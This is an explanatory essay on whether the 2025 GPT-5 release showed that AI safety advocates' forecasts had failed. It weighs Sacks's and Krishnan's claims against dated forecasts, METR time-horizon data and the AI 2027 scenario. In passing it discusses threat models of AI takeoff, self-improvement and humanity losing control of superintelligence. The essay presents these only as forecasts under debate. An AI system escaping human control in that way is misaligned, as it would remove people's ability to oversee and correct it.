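# What AI safety advocates had predicted, and what the 2025 slowdown arguments said they had predicted

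## What the dispute is about and how a forecast is read

AI safety advocates argue in public that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, possibly human extinction, and that building it calls for precautions. On 7 August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, a new model for its chatbot ChatGPT. Many users found it underwhelming. Within days, White House officials and some commentators said that events had proved the safety advocates, whom critics often call "doomers", wrong.

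The slowdown argument is roughly that the doomers had said AI was about to reach human level and then improve itself out of anyone's control, but GPT-5 turned out to be an ordinary product upgrade. So progress had slowed, the argument goes, and the warnings were wrong. Whether this is right depends on what AI did in 2025 and on what safety advocates had said it would do. Many of them put their forecasts in writing, often with probabilities, so anyone can check what they predicted.

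### The release of GPT-5

Expectations for GPT-5 had been building for more than two years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. The Wall Street Journal reported a delay to its successor in December 2024, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced another in April 2025, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*. By launch day, people were watching the model as a measure of whether AI was advancing rapidly or hitting a plateau, according to AP's *OpenAI releases GPT-5* (2025). OpenAI's announcement, *GPT‑5 and the new era of work* (2025), called it the company's "smartest, fastest, most useful model yet" at a time when nearly 700 million people used ChatGPT every week. Altman had boasted that it felt "like a PhD-level expert" in every topic, as the journalist Garrison Lovely recalls in Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*.

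Much of what went wrong with GPT-5 came from how OpenAI released it. GPT-5 was several models of different cost and strength, and software called a router sent each query to one of them. The router broke for part of the first day, so GPT-5 "seemed way dumber", as Altman admitted in an update that the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reproduced. OpenAI had also withdrawn its older models from ChatGPT all at once. Willison reports in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers* (2025) that the biggest complaint he came across was the loss of GPT-4o, until then the default for most users. OpenAI soon restored it for paying users.

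Some of the disappointment was about the size of the improvement, not bugs. William Falcon, who runs the AI platform Lightning AI, told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that every earlier step in the GPT series had been a massive jump and that "four to five was not noticeably better". The name also raised expectations, because OpenAI had taught people that a new whole number meant a much bigger model. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* argued that GPT-5 was a refinement that would once have been given a 4.5-type label, and that it fit the existing trend of measured progress. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who also called the release botched, added in *GPT-5: The Reverse DeepSeek Moment* that users had already received most of the gains since GPT-4 in instalments, through GPT-4o, o1 and o3, so the last step looked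 small. Both writers worry about advanced AI and had reasons to resist talk of a slowdown, but the point about instalments is easy to verify from the release dates.

Officials in Washington took the launch as evidence that broader predictions about AI had been wrong. Axios reported in *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* that Sacks, the White House special adviser for AI and crypto, said on Saturday 9 August that "Doomer narratives were wrong". His colleague Sriram Krishnan called the idea of imminent human-level AI "effectively proven wrong", and an economics blog reprinted Sacks's post under the heading *David Sacks is correct* (2025).

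### Whom the word "doomer" covers

The label covers people who disagree widely. *What is an "AI doomer"?*, an explainer from the site AISafety.info, separates those who think extinction from AI is plausible enough to justify some sacrifice to prevent it from those who think it is highly probable. The first group includes many AI researchers and several heads of AI companies, while the second includes the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that underlies modern AI, has put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, one of several estimates listed in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Lovely's interviews with the "doomer crowd" also include Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*. He, Eli Lifland and other co-authors published it in April 2025 as a detailed scenario in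 which AI research becomes automated during 2027.

Company leaders are called doomers too. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said in July 2025, "I get very angry when people call me a doomer". In the same interview he dismissed as nonsense the arguments of some "doomers" that nobody can build AI safely (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei escalates war of words with Jensen Huang*). Yet he has also given a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", which is above Hinton's range, though for a vaguer outcome. By November Sacks had extended the word to funders, in what he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Fortune, 2025). The "AI ethics" camp is usually not given the label. Its members also favour regulation but tend to think that others overstate the speed of progress.

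In a group this wide, "the doomers predicted X" will nearly always be true of some members, but it can't be true of all of them. It would be odd, for example, to hold Hinton to a date that Kokotajlo gave.

### What exactly is supposed to arrive

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is roughly AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all cognitive work, but more precise definitions differ. OpenAI officially defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Some forecasters ask when AI could replace 99% of current fully remote jobs, and one large survey asked researchers when machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. These thresholds could easily be reached years apart, so a predicted date for AGI means little without the definition used.

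The philosopher Toby Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers can discuss it sensibly from below, but once they are in the mist they will disagree about where it began. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord (2026) notes that by February 2026 a piece in Nature was arguing that existing systems already counted as AGI. In Ord's comparison, superintelligence, meaning AI far better than the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, is the clear air above the cloud.

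Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from automating AI research to superintelligence. When it starts and how fast it goes are separate forecasts. One person may expect a takeoff that begins in 2045 and lasts three months, and another may expect one that begins in 2028 and lasts ten years. Neither would expect to see a takeoff in 2025. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* says that forecasting takeoff is at least as important as forecasting the date of AGI, and that it gets far less attention.

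Some warnings are conditional claims with no date, of the form "if someone builds X, Y will follow". For example, Paul Christiano, who once led OpenAI's work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), wrote in September 2026 that if we build superintelligence without more robust alignment, he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it". Nobody built superintelligence in 2025, so nothing that happened that year could count for or against such a claim, and a critic may fairly say that its author is not risking much by making it.

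Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. A figure like that combines the chance that superintelligence arrives in that period with the chance of extinction if it does. Someone who gives 80% to superintelligence arriving within ten years, and 15% to extinction if it arrives, ends up at 12%. News that AI is advancing more slowly should lower the 80% but leave the 15% roughly unchanged.

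To gauge progress short of AGI, people on both sides often use the time horizon, a measure from the independent evaluator METR. It is the length of task, timed on human experts, at which METR predicts that an AI agent will succeed at a stated rate (METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* charts it at 50% and at 80%). An AI with a 50% time horizon of one hour completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person an hour, however long the AI itself takes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, put the best models of March 2025 at around 50 minutes and found that the figure had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, 50 minutes becomes 200 after fourteen months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) found that 2025's models kept up that pace. However, the tasks are software tasks, and METR also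 found in 2025 that agents often wrote working code that nobody could easily use without changes. A long time horizon may therefore overstate how much real work a model can take over.

### A forecast with numbers in it

A careful forecaster gives a probability distribution, which divides 100% among the years in which the event might happen and the possibility that it never does. Here is an invented one for AGI, made at the start of 2025.

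| Year | Chance of AGI in that period | Chance by the end of it | The same, after a 2025 without AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 3% | 3% | – |
| 2026 | 12% | 15% | 12% |
| 2027 | 25% | 40% | 38% |
| 2028 | 15% | 55% | 54% |
| 2029 | 10% | 65% | 64% |
| 2030 | 7% | 72% | 71% |
| 2031–2035 | 13% | 85% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | | |

The modal year, the single year the forecaster thinks most likely for AGI to arrive, is 2027. The median date in the same forecast, by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls about two-thirds of the way through 2028. The forecaster also thinks there is a 60% chance that 2027 will end without AGI.

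Real distributions tend to be skewed the same way, because AGI could come only a few years early but might come many decades late. Kokotajlo's distribution, as Ord reads it in 2026, peaked two years before its median. Ord's own 80% interval for transformative AI, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10%, runs from 3 years to 100. Reducing such a range to one year can mislead readers. Ord writes that academics may hope readers take a named year as the median, but most people take it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining".

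Mixing up mode and median can also manufacture a retreat. If a newspaper prints the imaginary forecaster's modal year in one article and the median in the next, its readers will see AGI slip from 2027 to 2028, though the forecaster hasn't changed a single number. The AI Futures Project complains that the Guardian and others set its old modal year against newer median-based figures in just this way. (The group's dates did lengthen as well.)

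A scenario such as *AI 2027* needs extra care to interpret because a story has to be specific. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that the authors chose what they thought most likely on the big questions, then filled in details they knew were individually unlikely. Even if ten independent details each have a 70% chance of coming true, the chance that all of them do is less than 3%. A wrong detail is therefore weak evidence against the authors' general view, and it is fairer to judge that view by their answers to the big questions.

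### What an uneventful year tells us

The imaginary forecaster gave a 97% chance that 2025 would end without AGI. If it does, they remove the 3% they had assigned to AGI in 2025 and scale up the remaining probabilities, which produces the table's last column. The chance of AGI by the end of 2027 falls from 40% to 38%, and the median moves back by about five weeks, from late August 2028 to early October. A sceptic who had said that AGI was impossible before 2050 would have given a 100% chance of no AGI in 2025. An onlooker who began at even odds between the two should therefore now favour the sceptic by about 51 to 49.

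Zvi (2025), in *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI*, gives the example of a person who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is rising, and who announces in 1911 that the danger was imaginary. The example is right that five years without a war did not refute the warning. But it is persuasive partly because we know what happened in 1914, and plenty of other warnings went unfulfilled because they were mistaken.

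A year in which progress itself stalled would be much stronger evidence. Suppose the models of 2025 had an 80% chance of keeping to the earlier trend if AGI is coming by the end of 2027, and a 50% chance if it is coming later or never. Starting from 38%, the forecast would fall to about 20% if models fell off the trend and rise to about 50% if they stayed on it. The slowdown argument can therefore be reasonable, but it needs evidence about the rate of progress across the field, and one disappointing product from one company is rather weak evidence of that.

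People who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to forecast higher test scores for 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*. But a year of rising scores won't settle every disagreement about timelines. Ege Erdil, who argues that AGI is decades off, differs from Lifland largely over how much the scores mean.

The forecaster still loses credibility if 2027 also ends without AGI, because they gave that outcome a 60% chance and the sceptic called it certain. The onlooker should then favour the sceptic by 5 to 3, and the forecaster's median moves later, to 2030.

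Loose wording can hide all of these differences. Zvi grants that Krishnan's dismissal of "imminent" AGI is reasonable if "imminent" means within six months or perhaps a year, but rejects it if the word means years rather than decades. Even "by 2027" is ambiguous. Zvi read it as before 2027 begins, and a commenter objected that it means by the end of that year. In the invented forecast, the probability is 15% under the first reading and 40% under the second.

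Checking a forecast attributed to the doomers requires finding out who made it, when, about what milestone and with what probability, then comparing it with what happened. If two people spent 2025 warning that AGI might be close, but one gave a 90% chance of AGI by the end of the year and the other gave 3%, only the first made a forecast that failed badly.

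## The case that the predictions failed

The best-known version of the case is a post that David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, published on X on 9 August 2025. Other critics, including some who would agree with him on little else, reached the same conclusion for quite different reasons.

### David Sacks's post

In the text that Marginal Revolution reprinted, Sacks wrote that the doomers had assumed a "rapid take-off" to AGI, in which the leading model would use its intelligence to improve itself, leave its rivals behind and quickly become a "godlike superintelligence". He cited three things as evidence of the opposite. The leading models had similar scores on benchmarks, the standard tests of AI ability. Their makers kept leapfrogging one another with new versions. And models were specialising in areas such as coding, mathematics or personality, when the doomers had supposedly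 expected one model to become all-knowing.

Sacks's main evidence is the leapfrogging, in which AI companies keep overtaking one another. In the takeoff he describes, a better model does better AI research and so helps build an even better model. A company in a full takeoff would gain more each month than its rivals, so they shouldn't be able to overtake it a few months later. Sacks wrote that leapfrogging "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". One could strengthen his argument by adding that the gap between first and second place should start widening before a takeoff, as companies get more help from their own models. But the leapfrogging shows that the doomers were wrong only if they expected a takeoff, or at least its early signs, by August 2025, and Sacks gave no date for their prediction.

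*Humanity in the Age of AI* (El Louadi, 2025) traces this picture of takeoff to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that an "ultraintelligent" machine could design still better machines, and to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 account covered both slow and fast takeoffs.

Sacks's main claim was about how evenly progress was spread among companies, so fast progress after August 2025 doesn't by itself refute it. He didn't claim that AI had stalled. He reported strong improvement in quality, usability and price, and said people should celebrate it as great engineering. He also acknowledged that the race was "highly dynamic", so the situation could change, and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended.

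The rest of the post explains why Sacks called the situation "Goldilocks". He wrote that five major American companies were competing at the frontier, though Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump’s AI czar plants flag in ‘doomer’ debate*, noted that it wasn't clear which five he meant. He quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power among many combinations of humans and AI. Sacks estimated that open-source models gave customers 80–90% of the capability for 10–20% of the cost. He thought the most likely dystopia was a marriage of corporate and state power, and argued that strong competition made it harder to bring about.

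The last of the disputed predictions was job loss. Sacks wrote that AI models were "still at zero" in setting their own objectives, and that people still had to prompt them heavily and check what they produced. He concluded that "apocalyptic predictions of job loss are as overhyped as AGI itself". Lichtenberg countered with a survey by the employment consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas, in which layoffs jumped 140% in July 2025, nearly half of them connected to AI and "technological updates". That figure covers one month and the category is loose, so it is weak evidence against Sacks's conclusion.

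Nowhere in the post did Sacks name a doomer or quote a forecast. The only person he quoted was Srinivasan, who agreed with him.

### Krishnan and Cowen

Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser for AI, wrote that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful" and was "effectively proven wrong", as Obsolete reports. His claim was about dates and is separate from what Sacks said about companies. If five companies all reached AGI in the same month of 2027, Krishnan would have been wrong, but Sacks would have been right that no single one ran away with the lead. Krishnan didn't say whose forecast he meant or how soon AGI would have to arrive to count as imminent.

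Krishnan had more support for his argument by December 2025, when he wrote that "timelines keep expanding". Kokotajlo had acknowledged that the *AI 2027* group's dates were now longer. Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025* (2025) quoted Krishnan's remark alongside an observation by Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, that a "short" timeline used to mean decades. Timelines had lengthened since early 2025 but were still shorter than they had been ten years before.

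The two men's views mattered because they helped shape policy. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt* repeats what a think-tank researcher told the Financial Times after GPT-5's release, that the administration's push to spread American AI abroad probably reflected a different belief about how likely a sudden takeoff was. Sacks left his White House post in 2026, and Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported in June that Krishnan planned to leave by the end of that month.

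Tyler Cowen, the economist who endorsed Sacks's post on Marginal Revolution, was "quite pleased with GPT-5" and thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. In April he had called OpenAI's earlier model o3 "AGI, seriously", a claim the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2025) rejected as absurd in *OpenAI’s o3 and Tyler Cowen’s Misguided AGI Fantasy*. Together, Cowen's two posts suggest the argument that AGI is already here and the world looks much as it did. This argument does not depend on a slowdown, and if it were true, it would be worse for the doomers than any delay. But it requires a low bar for AGI. If AGI must be able to replace nearly all remote workers, o3 was nowhere near it.

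### Gary Marcus's case against *AI 2027*

Marcus has long disputed the claim that making language models bigger will lead to AGI. In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, published in spring 2025, he criticized the AI 2027 forecast as "a work of fiction, not a work of science". But he also wants AI regulated, and complained that the United States had passed almost no laws about its risks, so he said he mostly saluted the forecast's aim of getting people to act.

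Much of Marcus's criticism concerns the scenario's first few steps, in which a fictional company has by late 2025 trained an AI that is "great at helping with AI research". Marcus accepted the scenario's description of mid-2025, when AI agents would be "stumbling" and prone to error. He doubted that anyone could get from there to reliable research agents in six months, and he thought that if that date slipped, every later one would too. This criticism is fairer than anything in Sacks's post, because Marcus named the forecast and the milestone, and said in advance that he expected the milestone to be missed.

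Marcus also calculated the odds of the story by supposing that it needs eight independent things to happen, each with a 5% chance. The chance of all eight would then be 0.05 to the eighth power, or about 1 in 25 billion. But he made up the 5% figure, and at 90% each, the chance of all eight would be 43%. He said that he assumed independence for simplicity, but the steps aren't independent, because a company that had automated its research would be more likely to make the next breakthrough. As with any detailed scenario, the low probability of this exact story is also little evidence of how likely other routes to a catastrophe are.

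His more damaging criticism draws on the authors' own appendix, which charts three forecasts for the arrival of the superhuman coder, an AI that does any coding task a top company's best engineer does, faster and more cheaply. Marcus noted that only one of the three gave even a 50% chance of this by 2027, and that all of them included a chance that it would arrive much later, possibly after 2050. He wrote that none of this doubt comes through in the thriller-like main text.

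The fictional AIs in *AI 2027* get so much better partly by training on synthetic data, which is material that AI systems generate themselves. Marcus granted that this had worked well for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. But nobody can check a synthetic answer about how a drone war between India and Pakistan would go, or what a 30% tariff would do to the world economy. This part of his case doesn't depend on any particular date. If he is right, rapid gains on checkable tasks could continue for years without adding up to AGI.

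Marcus thought the scenario was also doing harm. He called work like it "practically marketing materials" for OpenAI and Anthropic, which raise enormous sums from investors who believe AGI is near. He thought its plot, a race between the United States and China, would encourage hawks in both countries to spend more and go faster. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he later blamed doomers more widely for this, citing a tweet by Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, as typical of what he had heard from many of them. A forecast that helps companies raise money can still be correct, but their repeating it is poor evidence that it's true.

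In September 2025 Marcus made the case to a wider audience in a New York Times essay. He wrote that the chances of AGI by 2027 now seemed remote and that governments needed to rethink policies built on inflated expectations. He blamed Sam Altman for those expectations, saying Altman had implied that GPT-5 might amount to AGI. After Kokotajlo acknowledged the longer dates, Marcus returned to the scenario in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. He wrote that AGI was not coming in Donald Trump's second term, "and never was", and that national policy had followed a speculative idea whose critics could not get a hearing on popular podcasts.

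His own forecast is nearer than this might suggest. When the forecaster Peter Wildeford proposed that AGI was 4 to 15 years away, Marcus replied that they might agree on 8 to 15, or 2033 to 2040 counting from 2025.

### Five forecasts that critics attributed

Some critics were more specific than the White House about whom they had in mind. In *GPT5 and the end of naive AI futurism*, Karpf named Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who, by Karpf's account, insisted in 2024 that AGI would arrive by 2027. Karpf also named "the AI 2027 boys", who he said had given us about two years until the machines take over. He thinks enthusiasts and doomers both make the mistake of seeing a steep curve and assuming it will stay steep. Many technologies instead follow an S-curve, in which growth starts slowly, speeds up, and then levels off.

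Exponential growth and an S-curve are very hard to distinguish early on. On the standard S-curve, the logistic, a quantity that has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling is 1 − *p* times what it would have been under pure exponential growth. At a tenth of the ceiling, it is only 10% below the exponential, and measurements of AI are rarely precise enough to detect that difference. So Karpf is right that a good trend so far doesn't prove it will last.

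The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna criticized *AI 2027* within weeks of its publication. In *AGI*, an episode of their podcast, they treated it as science fiction about the "inevitability" of AGI by 2027 (Bender and Hanna, 2025). El Louadi, who teaches at the University of Tunis, criticized both *AI 2027* and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He wrote that both assert that superintelligence will "almost certainly" destroy humanity or make it obsolete within a decade. He countered that, as of November 2025, no AI had improved itself over many cycles without people, and that human researchers had come up with every major advance in design since 2023.

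Other critics focused more on what GPT-5 was supposed to be. In *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport compared the main stage of training to building a car, and the later refinements to souping it up. AI researchers had expected that more of the main stage would keep producing better models, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4. When that faltered, the companies turned to refining the models they had, and scores on particular tests rose without the large practical leaps people had once expected. Marcus told Newport he didn't hear many companies say the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024.

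The disappointment also rested on numbers. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the score rose from 44% with GPT-3 to 86% with GPT-4, and GPT-5 added only a few points. New Scientist's reporter cited this to Obsolete as evidence of slower progress, and El Louadi drew a similar conclusion from yearly gains on the same test, which he says fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But a score of 86% cannot rise another 16 points, so gains on MMLU were bound to shrink whether or not AI progress was slowing overall. Marcus reports that on launch night, bettors on the prediction market Polymarket cut OpenAI's chance of having the best model at the end of August from 75% to 14% in an hour. They were betting on OpenAI's rank among its rivals, though, which a stall across the whole field would not have changed.

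The forecasts that all these critics attributed to someone fall into five groups.

| Attributed forecast | Who attributed it, and to whom | Source given |
|---|---|---|
| AGI was due almost at once | Krishnan, to nobody in particular; Karpf, to Aschenbrenner and *AI 2027*; Bender and Hanna, to *AI 2027* | None from Krishnan; Karpf quotes a line of Aschenbrenner's; Bender and Hanna list the scenario as a reference |
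| The models of 2025 would be a great leap | Newport, to AI researchers; Marcus, to Altman and, for research agents by late 2025, to *AI 2027* | Marcus quotes the scenario on research agents |
| One company would pull away from the rest | Sacks, to "the Doomers" | None |
| Catastrophe was near and close to certain | El Louadi, to *AI 2027* and to Yudkowsky and Soares; Marcus, who describes *AI 2027* as a story in which AGI soon "kills us all" | El Louadi cites both works; Marcus discusses the scenario by name |
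| Mass job loss was coming | Sacks, to nobody in particular | None |

The computer scientist Ernest Davis also belongs in the second row. In a passage that Marcus quotes, Davis pointed to *AI 2027*'s prediction that AIs would have "PhD-level knowledge of every field" by the end of 2025. This is one of the few attributions with both a date and a quotation, so anyone can check it.

Sacks and Krishnan, who had the most influence on policy, gave no sources. Critics who did name a text repeatedly cited *AI 2027*, by a handful of authors. Some of the earliest predicted dates for AGI came from the companies. Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, recalls that Altman suggested in late 2024 that AGI might arrive in 2025, and that Elon Musk said 2025 or 2026.

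### Forecasts that reach policymakers, and dates that slip

The critics' best general point is that predictions about AGI had reached policymakers, and that somebody should check such predictions. This would hold even if the critics had attributed all five forecasts to the wrong people. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027* quotes an interview in which Vice President JD Vance told the columnist Ross Douthat, "I actually read the paper of the guy that you had on", referring to *AI 2027*. The AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* argues that talk of AGI adds "a veneer of inevitability" to debates about AI and gives governments an excuse not to deal with the harms of existing systems. A forecaster's hedges in an appendix don't help much if the official who acts on the forecast remembers only the year in the title.

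Critics also question predictions whose dates keep getting pushed back. Marcus pointed to driverless cars, which people in 2012 were told were five years away but which had reached only about 10 of the world's 20,000 cities by spring 2025. The post *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* argues more carefully that moving a date once is fine, but that someone who does it repeatedly should rethink the question from the fundamentals. Its examples include the forecasting site Metaculus, where the expected date of AGI moved from 2030 to 2033 within a year.

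Probability theory supports them here. If a forecaster expects to lower a probability next year, they already have a reason to lower it today. So a good forecaster's revisions should average out to about zero, and a long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the first number was wrong. Forecast dates are slightly different, because even a perfect forecaster's median moves back a little in an uneventful year, by about five weeks in the invented forecast. That effect is far too small to explain a slip of three years in less than one. Either the Metaculus forecasters learned something in 2025 that made AGI look further off, or they expected it too soon at the start of the year.

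## The case that the attacks misreported the predictions

Safety advocates began replying within days of Sacks's post. They made three independent arguments: hardly any of them had forecast AGI by 2025, GPT-5 was a poor test of how fast AI was improving, and their case for precaution had never depended on AGI arriving soon.

### Who had said 2025

Zvi wrote in September 2025 that approximately zero people had a median date for AGI of 2025 or earlier. The forecasters whom critics had named gave later dates. Aschenbrenner's date was 2027, and the *AI 2027* scenario also reached AGI in that year. Hinton gave a range of 5 to 20 years in 2023 and, according to *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, repeated it in 2024 and 2025. Even the 2023 range extends to 2043. Some of the best-known warnings of 2023 gave no date, including the open letter calling for a six-month pause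 and Yudkowsky's article in Time.

Elon Musk comes closest to a counterexample. He signed the pause letter, according to Obsolete, and later said that AGI would arrive in 2025 or 2026. But he also runs an AI company, and neither Sacks nor Krishnan named him.

Zvi's own guess for AGI was 2031, which he said he held loosely. He thought it was reasonable to treat AGI in 2026 as practically impossible, but not AGI in 2027.

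All this rebuts the claim that safety advocates had promised AGI by August 2025. It is weaker against the milder claim that they expected AGI too soon, since a forecast of 2027 could look too early in 2025 even though it had not yet failed.

Garrison Lovely put the milder charge to 20 people who study or advocate AI safety, in interviews that MIT Technology Review published in December 2025. Most said they now expected dangerous systems slightly later than they had a year earlier, Obsolete reports. The AI researcher Jeffrey Ladish said, "Thank God we have more time". Kokotajlo's forecast had also moved later, but he thought AI policy was getting worse, and he called Sacks's and Krishnan's posts "deranged and/or dishonest".

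By Lovely's account, the 20 interviewees, who included the modern AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, still believed that AGI was possible and incredibly dangerous. Helen Toner accepted that timelines might now be a little longer, but said most people in AI still expected AGI somewhere between the next few years and 20 years, far sooner than they once had. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor who wrote a book on why we should worry about controlling AI, said the concern "isn't about imminence". Hinton, whom the magazine billed as not sure what's coming, said Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, had come to share his worries. The two had recently gone to China to discuss the dangers with a member of the Politburo.

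Most of the people under attack had conceded something by moving their predicted dates toward the critics' view, though not nearly as far as the critics would have wanted.

### GPT-5 as a test of progress

Each earlier generation of GPT had taken roughly 100 times as much computing power to pretrain as the one before. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. GPT-5 got no such increase, according to Rohan Pandey, who worked on it at OpenAI. Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* quoted him the day after the launch. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) says GPT-5 probably took even less computing power to train than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released earlier that year.

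OpenAI could get a better model for less because post-training, the stage that refines a pretrained model, had changed. Companies used to spend about a hundredth as much on it as on pretraining. From around September 2024, new techniques for training "reasoning" models made extra post-training so productive that a company could cut pretraining about tenfold and get the same performance. In Epoch AI's illustration, a model built with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one that would once have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. Applying the new techniques to a model as big as GPT-4.5 would have required more experiments and data, and OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models were better at coding than its own.

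Altman also said that OpenAI was so short of chips that another giant model would have disappointed many of the people who wanted to use it, so the company built one that was cheap to run. Obsolete puts the price of processing a million tokens (words and word fragments) at $37.50 for GPT-4 and $3.44 for GPT-5.

Marcus thought this defence made things worse for OpenAI. He pointed out that GPT-4.5 was much bigger than GPT-4 and that OpenAI had meant it to be GPT-5. If a company that had raised tens of billions of dollars to scale up its models had stopped doing so, he argued, scaling was presumably no longer worthwhile. He has a point. Epoch AI also thinks GPT-4.5 was probably an attempt at GPT-5, and even some safety researchers took OpenAI's choice as a sign that pretraining was improving models less than it used to. That counts against the prediction that bigger pretraining runs alone would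 produce AGI. But companies had found another way to improve their models, and whether AI progress as a whole slowed down depends on how well it worked.

METR's time horizon is the most convenient measure for this because it covers models released years apart. Most of these figures come from Obsolete, and the o3 figure comes from *tdko's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | Released | Length of task completed half the time |
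|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | May 2020 | 9 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 36 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 1 hour 32 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |

The horizon grew about 33-fold from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and about 27-fold from GPT-4 to GPT-5. Obsolete concedes that this suggests a relative slowdown, but the first jump took 34 months and the second took 29. The horizon therefore doubled every 6.7 months before GPT-4 and every 6.1 months after it, so progress by this measure was slightly faster in the second period. The figures for the older models are rough, and the difference is too small to support a firm conclusion.

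Before GPT-5 came out, METR had published a trend in which the time horizon of the best models doubled every seven months. Those models had a horizon of around 50 minutes in March 2025, so the trend implied about 82 minutes by August. GPT-5 reached 137 minutes. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, called it "somewhat above-trend". Interconnects' *GPT-5 and the arc of progress*, by a commentator outside the safety camp, says it led the field but was "just in line with trends".

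The step from o3 to GPT-5 disappointed people. The horizon grew by about half in less than four months, which is a doubling time of around six and a half months, an ordinary pace. Four months of ordinary progress was never going to impress people as much as GPT-4 had, and most people were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old. Transformer acknowledged that GPT-5 did about as well as o3 on several coding tests, barely beat Anthropic's latest model on another, and fell well behind xAI's Grok 4 on a set of puzzles that are easy for people but hard for AI.

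A comparison with older models shows a much larger improvement. On SWE-bench Verified, a test made from real programming problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.8% in late 2023 and GPT-5 solved 65%, according to Obsolete. Dean Ball, who had just left a job in Trump's White House, thought the best models had improved more between April 2024 and April 2025 than between GPT-3 and GPT-4.

The trend in test scores was intact, but that doesn't show that GPT-5 was as useful as its scores imply, and plenty of people had seen little benefit. According to METR, on tasks that take a skilled person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. METR also ran a randomised trial in which experienced programmers worked on their own open-source projects with and without AI tools. METR's *Progress Report June-August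 2025* (2025) says the tools made them 19% slower, although they believed they were working faster. The trial used tools from early 2025, before GPT-5, but it makes Marcus's report of unimpressed companies easier to believe.

Zvi compared the reaction to GPT-5 with the panic of January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model called r1. Many people concluded that China had caught up, partly because they had heard that r1 cost only six million dollars. Zvi thought r1 was a good model some way behind the best, and that its low reported cost, attractive app and lucky timing made it look better than it was. He thought circumstances had made GPT-5 look worse than it was. People assumed it had cost far more than it did and first tried it on a day when it was malfunctioning. Many also judged it by the quick version that answers casual questions, although OpenAI's real progress was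 in the slower "Thinking" and "Pro" versions.

Benedict Evans (2025), a technology analyst who took no part in the safety argument, blamed the backlash against GPT-5 on its name and on how Altman and his colleagues had talked about superintelligence. Obsolete suggests that OpenAI could have given the name to o3, which it announced in December 2024 with large gains on some of the hardest tests in mathematics, programming and science. The same models would then have come out in the same order, but the August 2025 release would have been a modest update to GPT-5.

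Zvi also conceded that OpenAI had overhyped GPT-5 and that the step up from o3 was far smaller than the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. But he doubted that GPT-5 had changed many minds in the White House. Officials there already talked about the AI race in terms of market share for American chips, so he thought the disappointing launch had given them a talking point for a policy they already had.

### Precaution without a near date

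Toner told Lovely that if AGI were possible within the next 30 years, a lot of people should be working on it now. On this view, a delay of a few years is welcome but changes little, because nobody yet knows how to control such systems and learning how may take a long time.

The views of Marcus, one of the critics, give this some support. He thinks AGI is at least eight years away and wants society to work much harder on AI safety. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he writes that even 10 to 20 years is "not a lot". Zvi thought most readers of Marcus's New York Times essay would have been astonished to learn that its author expected AGI so soon.

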